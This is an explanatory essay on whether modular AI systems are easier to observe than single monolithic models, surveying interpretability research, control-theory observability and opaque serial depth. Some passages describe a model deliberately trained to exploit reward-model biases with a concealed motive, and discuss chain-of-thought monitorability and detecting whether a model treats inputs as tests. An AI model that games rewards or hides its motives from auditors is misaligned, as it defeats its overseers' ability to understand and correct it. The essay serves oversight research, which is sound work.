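# Whether modular AI systems are easier to observe than monolithic models

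## What modular systems are and why they might be easier to observe

A modular AI system consists of separate parts, called modules, each with its own function and limited connections to the others. In some voice assistants, for example, one program turns speech into text, another works out what the user wants, and another composes the reply. An interface is the channel through which one module passes information to another. A monolithic model does the entire job in one network, which its makers train as a whole without assigning named functions to its parts. Most people would call the large language models behind chatbots monolithic, though some have internal divisions that complicate the label.

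People often claim that modular systems are easier to observe. Every AI system computes intermediate values, called internal states, between its input and its final output. Observability is how well an observer can record those values, read them and use them correctly, for instance to find the cause of a mistake. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, makes a strong version of the claim, that specialised modules make the steps of inference explicit and that engineers can inspect and debug each module's output on its own. Software engineers had similar hopes for modular programs by the early 1970s. Whether those hopes carry over to neural networks depends on how the networks compute and on what "modular" means, since people use the word for at least three different things.

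### How a neural network computes

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. Layer i computes hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁), where hᵢ is the list of its activations and fᵢ is the function it applies, and this continues until the last layer produces the output.

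Training sets the network's weights. The network processes an example, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the desired one. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Because the loss measures only the output, this procedure does not reward activations that a person could read.

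Most language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers that the layers revise in turn. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token, and the better one token's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value it adds. The feed-forward part then processes each token's numbers separately. The model produces its output one token at a time, and it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. The cache is a kind of working memory made of numbers, and an engineer who runs the model can copy it at any moment.

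Many recent models also produce a chain of thought, which is text that the model writes for itself while working towards an answer. This text is an important exception to the idea that monolithic models show nothing readable before they finish, because it is an intermediate state in ordinary language. A readable chain of thought is not necessarily what researchers call faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

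The activations themselves are much harder to read, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that it would be convenient if each neuron instead stood for one clean feature of the input, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron in an image model that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no known common element. Polysemanticity is common. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations capturing more than half the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons (under 2%) in GPT-2, an early language model.

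One cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Two neurons define a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can represent five features there by spacing their directions 72 degrees apart and allowing some overlap. A feature present at strength 1 then adds about 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and about −0.81 to those of the two more distant features. Setting negative readings to zero removes the negative errors, and applying a small negative offset beforehand removes the positive ones. This works well when features are sparse, so that two of them seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes the drawback as interference, which the network has to filter out. An observer who looks at either neuron alone sees a mixture of features.

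### Three things people call modular

Richard Ngo, who has written on AI safety, distinguishes architectural modularity, where a system contains several networks trained on different objectives, from emergent modularity, where a single network develops modules during training. He counts modularity as emergent only if the weights form a modular structure and the modules correspond to particular functions. The distinction is useful, but it leaves out many networks that designers divide into parts and then train together on one objective. Because these networks have designed parts but face the same training pressures as an undivided network, they are better treated separately.

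Pipelines and agent teams are the clearest examples of modular architecture. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses the term "compound AI system" for any system that tackles a task with multiple interacting components. A common type is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. Another is a team of language-model agents that divide up a task and send each other messages. The components are typically trained separately, or not trained at all, as with a search index or a calculator. They usually pass each other text or records with named fields. Many of them are not differentiable, which means there is no way to calculate how a small change inside them would alter the final result. Backpropagation therefore cannot run through the whole system as it does through a single network.

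*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) describes networks with designed parts in terms of modules, a routing function that selects which modules are active for a given input, and an aggregation function that combines their outputs. Designers can fix the routing by hand if they know beforehand what each module is for. One of the paper's examples combines a module for the Guaraní language with a module for parsing sentence structure. No one has annotated Guaraní sentences for parsing, so engineers have to train the two modules separately, but they can use them together. The network can also learn the routing, as in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. The designers of these models decide where the boundaries between modules lie, but not what any module does. With either kind of routing, the modules generally exchange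 unlabeled lists of activations.

Modular structure can also arise without anyone designing it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such structure in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They assembled 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored every feed-forward neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron, and kept the top 0.1%. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. When the researchers replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from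 the alternative problem, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

These results are striking for systems that nobody divided into modules, and they make it hard to claim that monolithic models lack internal organisation. But the organisation is less tidy than the averages suggest. Even within a domain, most of the top neurons differed from one task to another, and disabling the social-reasoning neurons reduced performance on other social tasks by only 7.9%. More importantly for an observer, a group of neurons with a common function still lacks a known and limited set of connections. Han and colleagues established which neurons matter for which tasks, but left for later work how, say, the language neurons feed the reasoning ones.

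Modules can also exist where no single neuron is specialised. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and examined two unrelated ones, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Their criterion was double dissociation, borrowed from neuroscience, which requires that removing one component damage only the first function and removing another damage only the second. In networks with one type of activation function (tanh), a division by neurons scored 0.00 on their index. When they allowed a rotation of the whole space of activations, so that a component could be a combination of many neurons, the score rose to 0.37. With a more general linear transformation, it rose to 0.47.

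Finding that angle required training examples from each of the two tasks, so an observer has to know which functions to separate before they can see the separation. The number of modules can also depend on the observer. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, into 10, 15 or 20 groups, and identified each group's function from a language model's summaries of the inputs that activated it most. With 10 groups, one was for algorithmic programming. With 20, that group split into several, including one for analysing and debugging code. Both groupings may be good, but the researchers chose the number of groups, whereas any observer can find the boundary between a search engine and a language model.

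### The case for modules

The most immediate attraction of a modular system is that its designers name some of its intermediate values and decide what they represent, so engineers don't have to work that out later. For example, if a voice assistant books a table for the wrong day, an engineer can open the transcript and see whether "Tuesday" had already become "Thursday" before the booking module received it.

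Modular systems also give an observer fewer places to look. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models that Han and colleagues studied, has 80 layers, and each passes 8,192 numbers per token to the next. That is about 655,000 numbers per token, not counting anything inside the layers. A chain of three modules has only two interfaces, but each module may be a large network with just as many activations of its own. The observer therefore saves effort only by treating the modules as closed boxes, which is reasonable as long as each module does what its label indicates.

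Developers can also test modules separately. Parnas's classic software engineering paper, *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), opens with a passage from a 1970 textbook, according to which programmers can test each module independently and trace system errors to specific modules, "thus limiting the scope of detailed error searching". Parnas adds that it should be possible to study a system one module at a time. Monolithic models offer no obvious way to do this, because developers cannot isolate and test the part that does arithmetic without first establishing that such a part exists.

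A related argument about how faults spread draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which examined disasters in high-risk technologies. Perrow classified systems by complexity, meaning how densely their components interconnect, and by coupling, meaning how strongly and quickly a change in one component affects the others. Operators of a complex system get limited, indirect and ambiguous data, while operators of a linear system can see which component is doing what. Some writers on AI safety conclude that developers should prefer small specialised modules to large general models. There is room between modules for a check or a delay before a bad value spreads further, and an operator can replace one faulty module without retraining the rest.

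Faults can also arise between components. Paul and Nandy's *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems with two or more interacting AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 51% of them, the system kept producing wrong outputs that passed every health check. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one case, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's search index with a new embedding model, the component that turns text into numbers for comparison, while incoming queries still went through the old one. The average similarity between queries and retrieved documents dropped from 0.78 to 0.41. The search component kept returning documents, the language model kept writing fluent answers from them, and nine days passed before a user complained.

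Logging at the interface would have shown the drop in similarity, so the drop is not simply evidence against modules. The monitoring covered each component's speed and error rate but not the relation between components. When Paul and Nandy injected faults into a six-component test system, automatic checks between the components caught 73% of the silent failures. Their collection includes no monolithic systems, so it doesn't show whether comparable faults would have stayed hidden longer in a single model.

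Perhaps the most interesting argument for modules is that they need a shared data format, which an observer can learn to read. Suppose a task requires two modules with different abilities. A message from one must consistently pick out a particular action the other can perform, or the modules can't work together. If there are many possible requests and they have elements in common, an efficient message will also be made of elements arranged in a regular way. An observer who works out this format once can then read every message that uses it, and can alter a message with fairly predictable results, because the channel exists to carry that information. On this view, interfaces are the best parts of a system to decode, including any that have formed inside an undivided network.

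The argument gives good reason to expect consistency at the interface, but much less reason to expect that a person could read what passes through it. Several thousand activations may follow a fixed convention that formed during training and matches no human vocabulary. The observer would then face the same problem of superposition at the interface that makes single neurons so hard to interpret.

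Few studies have directly tested whether modules make internal states more readable, and Luthra's test is small. Luthra recorded activations from one layer of Mistral-7B, a language model, on 200 short prompts in four domains, and used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few features. One autoencoder with 1,024 features handled all the prompts, while the modular version used four autoencoders, one per domain, with 256 features each. The overlap between the features active for different prompts in the same domain rose from 55.7% with the single autoencoder to 71.1% with the four, which Luthra takes as a sign of more stable representations. However, only 6.2% of features were exclusive to one domain, compared with 5.0% ± 1.0 under random assignment.

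Even the gain in stability is open to doubt. Luthra writes that it persists when the two conditions have equal capacity, but the paper's appendix states that stability was not measured in the equal-capacity control. An autoencoder with a quarter as many features, trained on fifty similar prompts, might well reuse the same features more often for reasons unrelated to modularity. The experiment also divided only the instrument for reading the model, not the model itself.

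### The case against

Whoever runs a monolithic model can record all of its internal activity. Han and colleagues describe this simultaneous access to every neuron and connection as an advantage over studying the brain. A modular system can be harder to record. If one of its modules is a commercial model accessed over the internet, the engineer sees only that module's input and output text, because the activations stay on the provider's servers. Some methods of analysis also require a single connected network. The scoring method that Han and colleagues used needs to know how sensitive the final answer is to each neuron, which backpropagation can calculate within a single network. A search engine or code interpreter in the middle of a system would interrupt that calculation. So if modular systems have an advantage, it must be that their internal states are easier to interpret, because monolithic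 models have the advantage in recording them.

A more awkward objection comes from the tradition that made modules popular. Parnas compared two designs for a program that generates every version of a line of text that can be made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then lists the versions of all the lines in alphabetical order. In the first design, each module carries out one step and leaves a table in memory for the next. In the second, each module hides one design decision from all the others. For example, other modules can get a particular character of a line from the storage module, but no information about how it stores the lines. Changing the storage format would affect every module in the first design but only one in the second.

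Parnas preferred the second design and also thought it easier to understand, though he called this a subjective judgement. He chose its interfaces "to reveal as little as possible" about the inner workings of each module. The first design keeps the table of shifts in memory, where anyone can inspect it, but in the second the table may never exist, because the module can calculate each character when another module requests it. Parnas also designed the alphabetising module so that its user could not detect when the sorting took place. The modularity that helps a programmer understand the code can therefore remove the intermediate values that an observer of the running program would want to read.

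A good interface in Parnas's sense carries only what the receiving module needs, and the cause of an error may well lie in something the message left out. Parnas was hiding information from other modules, not from the people who maintain them, and a maintainer can always add a log inside a module. But if the module is a neural network, that log contains activations, not the readable messages that an interface can provide.

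A system built from separate modules may also fail to divide its computation between them. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a toy network from two modules of 25 neurons and showed each module a different handwritten digit. Each module had to recognise its own digit, but the correct response also depended on whether the two digits had the same parity, so in principle the modules needed to share only one bit of information. Béna and Goodman varied p, the proportion of possible connections between the modules that were present, and measured structural separation as Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p), which has a maximum of 0.5. Even when Q was above 0.4, with fewer than about one in nine possible connections present, the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections remained. Separate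 inputs and a narrow bottleneck at the output both encouraged specialisation. These networks are far smaller than a language model, but they show that dividing a network into modules does not guarantee that the modules will specialise.

Training tends to blur the boundaries between modules because mixing functions is often efficient. If designers train a world model, a goal module and a planner together, the world model can improve the final score by sorting things into categories that already suit the goals, and the planner can learn habits that serve those goals without using the goal module. Each module then contains some of what, according to the labels, belongs in the others. Something similar happens to hand-written software that people optimise for years. In InnoDB, the storage engine of the MySQL database, a function that runs in the inner loop of almost every SELECT query has more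 than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. If engineers train the parts of a pipeline separately, there is no such pressure to mix functions unless they later tune the whole pipeline for a better final score.

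## Setting up a fair comparison with a monolithic model

Even if each module keeps to one function, a modular system could be harder to observe than a single model, or easier in one respect and harder in another. This is because "easier to observe" covers at least four tests, each needing its own evidence: whether anyone can record the internal state, whether a person or program can read the record, whether what they read is faithful to the computation that produced the output, and whether it helps someone predict what the system will do or repair it.

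### Recording, reading, faithfulness and use

Recording is the easiest to establish. The observer lists the values they can capture, then checks the list by replay. They load the recorded state into the system, run the remaining steps with the same random seed, and see whether the output is the same. Anyone who has a monolithic model's weights can do this. Replay can be harder for a team of agents, because a search index may have changed since the recording or a provider may have updated a rented model.

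To read a recorded value, rather than just give it a plausible label, an observer has to recover something from it, on new cases, that they couldn't have guessed from the input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how easily a test can omit this control. It re-examines an experiment in which language models had to predict labels that other researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Each label reflected how far a fact the model had learned (the capital of France is Paris) outweighed a contrary statement in the prompt (it is Rome). In one version, with three possible labels, Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. A simple classifier did better, scoring 50% on Llama's labels and 57% on Gemma's, even though it used only the initial embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", taken before the model had processed anything.

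An observer who reads the messages between modules needs the same control as a study of whether models can report on themselves. If a planning module's message restates the user's request, a reader can predict the message perfectly from the request and learns nothing about the planner.

To test faithfulness, the observer has to change the state, leave everything else alone, and check that the output changes as the reading predicts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar criterion to separate built-in interpretability from tools that researchers apply afterwards. A component counts as built in only if it lies on the path of the computation, so that modifying it directly alters the output.

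A monolithic model can sometimes pass this test too. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found groups of internal features for Dallas, for Texas and for saying the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers could therefore read the intermediate step and confirm that the model used it, though they also found a shortcut operating alongside it.

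To test whether readings are useful, researchers can give two groups of observers the same job, such as finding a planted fault, and the same information, except that only one group gets the readings. Correctly predicting a failure nobody has yet seen is also good evidence that the readings are useful. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced how a small model trained on Python code decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

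### The rank test from control theory

Engineers have had an exact definition of observability since about 1960, when Rudolf Kálmán introduced it for linear dynamical systems. In his sense, a system is observable if its outputs over time are enough to determine its entire internal state. The standard form is

x′ = Ax, y = Cx

where x is a list of n state values, x′ is their rate of change, the matrix A describes how the states affect one another, and the matrix C describes what the sensors pick up. The states are observable exactly when the matrix that stacks C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent. The reason is fairly intuitive. The observer sees y, which equals Cx, and can also measure how fast y changes, which equals CAx, how fast that rate changes, which equals CA²x, and so on. Each of these supplies further equations about the same n unknowns, and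 n independent equations are enough to solve for them.

Take two states and one sensor, with A = [[a, b], [c, d]] and C = [1, 0]. Written out, the system is

x₁′ = ax₁ + bx₂
x₂′ = cx₁ + dx₂
y = x₁

Here CA = [a, b], so the stacked matrix is [[1, 0], [a, b]]. Its determinant is b, so its rank is 2 only if b is not zero. In that case the observer can calculate the second state from the output and its derivative as x₂ = (y′ − ay)/b. If b is zero, the output is y(0)eᵃᵗ regardless of x₂, so the observer cannot determine x₂ from it. The value of c does not affect observability, because c describes how the visible state influences the hidden one.

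The two states can represent two modules. If the modules are completely separate, b and c are both zero, and measuring the first module reveals nothing about the second. Adding a sensor on x₂ fixes this, because C becomes the identity matrix and the rank is 2 for any values of a, b, c and d. With a sensor only on x₁, very weak coupling is nearly as bad as none, because the observer has to divide by b to estimate x₂. If b is 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the measured rate of change becomes an error of 10 in the estimate. A designer who cuts the connections between modules therefore has to add logs, because an outsider can no longer use those connections to infer what a module is doing.

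All this is only an analogy for learned networks, which are nonlinear. More importantly, Kálmán's engineer recovers quantities whose meaning they already know, such as a temperature or a speed. Someone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can record every state, so the model trivially passes the rank test, but recording a state does not amount to understanding it. Functional observability, a variant which requires only that the observer can estimate some chosen quantity that depends on the state, is closer to what an auditor usually wants. An auditor seldom needs all 8,192 numbers in an activation, but may well need to know whether the model has classified its input as a likely test.

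### What tools recover from a monolithic model

A fair comparison should test modular systems against a monolithic model equipped with the best available tools for reading its internals. As of late 2026, those tools recover a good deal of information, though they differ greatly in coverage and cost.

Probes take the least compute. An observer collects activations from examples with and without some property, then fits a linear classifier to predict the property from them. Once fitted, a probe can be run on very large numbers of tokens. A k-sparse probe is limited to k neurons, so it also measures how concentrated the information is. But the observer has to think of the property in advance and find labelled examples of it. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

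With sparse autoencoders, the tool in Luthra's test, the observer does not have to choose a property beforehand. The observer labels each feature in the autoencoder's dictionary by looking at the texts that activate it. The features never reproduce an activation exactly, and a dictionary can lack concepts that were rare in its training data. A list of active features also does not show how one leads to another, so an explanation requires further analysis.

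Attribution graphs supply some of those connections. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates a model's feed-forward layers using features of which only a few are active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. With 10 million features on an 18-layer model, the reconstruction error was about 11.5%, and an average of 88 features were active per token. With 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was still 21.7%, with 235 active per token. When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's feed-forward layers with the transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

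To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed and add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and the graph shows how much each feature contributed to later ones. Error nodes have no interpretation, so it matters how much of the influence passes through them. The completeness score measures this locally. It takes the share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes and averages these shares, giving more weight to the nodes that matter most to the output. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that travels from the input to the output without passing through any error node. For example, if nine-tenths of the influence were free of error at every step, a four-step chain would retain 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

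Laboratories with modest resources can produce such graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for this purpose, was used to train a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 processors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a method that divides a fixed total of 360 active features per token among the layers as needed.

| Source and setting | Replacement score | Completeness score |
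|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt, separate transcoder for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, same prompt, cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *CLT-Forge*, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, average of 100 prompts | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The table cannot rank the methods across sources because the models and prompts differ. A high score also does not mean that a person can read the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a model's full set of raw neurons would score a perfect 1.0, since nothing in it is an approximation. When the comparison allowed only 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than plain neurons and another did not. Ameisen and colleagues had found a clear advantage for transcoders, so the size of that advantage evidently depends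 on the transcoder and on how the researcher trims the neurons.

Faithfulness is a weaker point. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the original model and its stand-in and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, its graphs also don't show why the model attended where it did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer to features that respond to the text after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

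Natural-language autoencoders produce something much easier to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

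FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over examples. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what the researchers would get by guessing h̄ every time. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, which kept the later descriptions in ordinary English, but the descriptions still contained many false claims about the text the model had read. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. A description can do this and still be false, just as "the man drinking a martini" may pick out the right guest when his glass contains water. In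 line with this argument, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a closely related system picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

More training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, but Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had to curb its growth by training descriptions to fit a range of possible activations instead of a single one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that all their evaluations improved early in training, but that some auditing results could get worse with further training. Even a true description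 may not be faithful in the sense that matters here. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests each claim in a description against the activation, but explicitly doesn't test whether the claims describe what the model goes on to compute.

Interventions give some evidence on that last point. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about grabbing a carrot, it ends the second line with "rabbit", and descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line already mention rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits in a description with references to mice, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. This changed the rhyme as they intended about half the time.

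The best case for these autoencoders is that they help people find the causes of a model's behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the autoencoders' descriptions kept referring to the user's supposed Russian background well before the reply began. That led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In a more controlled test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and automated auditors had to find this motive without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders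 revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive. The success rate is low, but an observer of a modular system should have to beat it on a comparable task.

The descriptions also take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 processors each. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would take about five million tokens.

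Developers can instead train a monolithic model to be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in their sparsest models, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They did not assign a function to any part of the model. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform the task while every other neuron or channel was held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. One complete circuit, for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, had 12 nodes and 9 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the individual weights in sparse models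 have understandable roles, far more than in dense models.

These are probably the most complete explanations so far of what a transformer computes, but they cover small models and easy tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

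### What to hold equal

The study of those circuits is a good model for comparing modular and monolithic systems, because the researchers matched the sparse and dense models in ability, tested them on the same tasks and analyzed them with the same method. Task accuracy is the first thing to match, since a system may look clearer because it does less. When Gao, Rajaram and colleagues made their models sparser at a fixed size, the circuits became smaller, but the models became worse at predicting text. Comparing only the circuits would have missed that loss. Checking which cases each system gets right also helps, because two systems with 90% accuracy may fail on different questions, and failing on the hard ones leaves less behavior to explain.

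Size is harder to match, because modular networks often have two relevant sizes. Suppose a network has 64 billion parameters in total but uses only 8 billion for any one token. An undivided model with 64 billion parameters would use eight times as many per token, leaving the observer with much more computation to explain. Matching only total parameters therefore favours the modular network. Matching only active parameters, by using an undivided model with 8 billion, can also favour the modular network, because it has more neurons across which to spread its concepts and may need less superposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that, among models without modules, larger ones with the same number of nonzero weights were both more capable and more interpretable. It is best to run both comparisons, because an advantage over only the 8-billion model might come from having more neurons, and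 an advantage over only the 64-billion model might come from using fewer parameters per token. The reading tools should match in size too, unlike the single large autoencoder and the four small ones in Luthra's test.

The compute budget should cover training, running and interpreting the system. A sparse model may be easier to understand than a dense one of equal ability, but if it needs 100 times as much compute, the developer could have used the difference to interpret the dense one. Comparisons with agent teams are usually unbalanced in the amount of text. Five agents that exchange long messages leave more to read than one model that answers immediately, but the single model could use the same number of tokens for a chain of thought. This would also tend to reduce its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step. If the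 single model isn't given those tokens, the experiment measures the benefit of writing more as well as the benefit of modules.

The observer's effort is the easiest factor to overlook. A researcher who spends a day on each circuit in a monolithic model and ten minutes on each log from a modular system will probably find the monolithic model easier to understand. The observers of the two systems should have similar skills and equal time, including time for preparation such as training a transcoder or designing a logging format. They should also work on randomly chosen cases and report their failures. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they selected successes, and a collection of well-explained agent failures would have the same bias.

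One way to control for effort is to use the same auditing model throughout and vary only its tools and data, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. Their audit also suggests that more records do not always make a system easier to observe. Auditors with only the pretraining data, which contained the decisive documents, did better than auditors with all the training data, who mostly searched the later material because they expected the fault to be there. Maintainers of a modular system that logs everything could also search the wrong records.

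Equal access is often impossible in practice, because a team built on rented models may expose fewer activations than a single open-weight model. Singh and colleagues wanted to repeat an experiment on Claude models, but nobody outside Anthropic could access the relevant model, so they used four open-weight models instead. A company choosing between two products should compare them with the access it will actually have, even if this puts the modular one at a disadvantage. A researcher who wants to know whether modularity itself helps should build the team from open-weight models, so that the observer can use probes and autoencoders inside the modules as well as on the single model.

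## Measuring the computation hidden between readable points

Giving a single model the same number of tokens as an agent team makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't measure how much either system can compute between one piece of text and the next. That amount depends on the system's design, and an observer can estimate it without running the system.

The idea comes from an argument about single models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that language models have to write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks. Within a transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from the last layer can reach the first layer again only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. So if a task needs a long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to carry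 out some of them through text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measurement in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Their measurement applies to any system whose computation can be drawn as a diagram, so it can be used to compare a chain of modules with a single network.

### How the measure works

Serial depth counts the steps that have to happen one after another. A network may perform millions of multiplications, but they add only one step if none depends on another's result. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because adding in pairs leaves four sums, then two, then one. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

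Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole computation as a circuit, in which each gate performs one simple operation. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding them or taking the larger, or it can apply a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Many circuits can compute the same function f, so its depth is that of the shallowest one:

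Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (longest path in C)

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without this restriction, a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would make any network look shallow.

Theory gives a good reason to count serial steps rather than total computation. If widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits, even very wide ones, cannot solve some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, including a standard form of planning. A system with few serial steps between readable points is therefore unlikely to do much planning without writing any of it down.

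The next step is to mark the readable nodes, which are the points in the circuit where a person could understand the value. The system's inputs and outputs always count, and so does every token that an ordinary language model writes. Each readable node u is then some function fᵘ of the readable nodes that come before it, and

opaque serial depth = max over readable nodes u of Depth(fᵘ)

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually intractable. However, any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, and the network's own code describes one. The algorithm starts at each readable node and works backwards. For every node v it calculates

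d(v) = cost(v) + max d(w) over the nodes w that feed into v

where cost(v) is the number of steps that v's own operation takes, and d(w) counts as zero whenever w is readable. The largest total at any readable node is the bound for the system.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to apply its activation function. Each neuron in the second takes 4 steps, one to multiply its four inputs by their weights, two to add the products, and one to apply its activation function. The output neuron takes 3 steps because it multiplies and adds in the same way but has no activation function. The network's depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

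Suppose a designer could make one of the hidden layers readable. Choosing the first would divide the path into stretches of 2 and 7, so the opaque serial depth would be 7. Choosing the second would give stretches of 6 and 3, and a depth of 6. With both readable, the depth would be 4. Because the depth is the length of the longest hidden stretch, a readable point reduces it most when it falls near the middle of that stretch. A pipeline with nine small, well-documented modules and one large opaque network has the same opaque serial depth as the large network alone.

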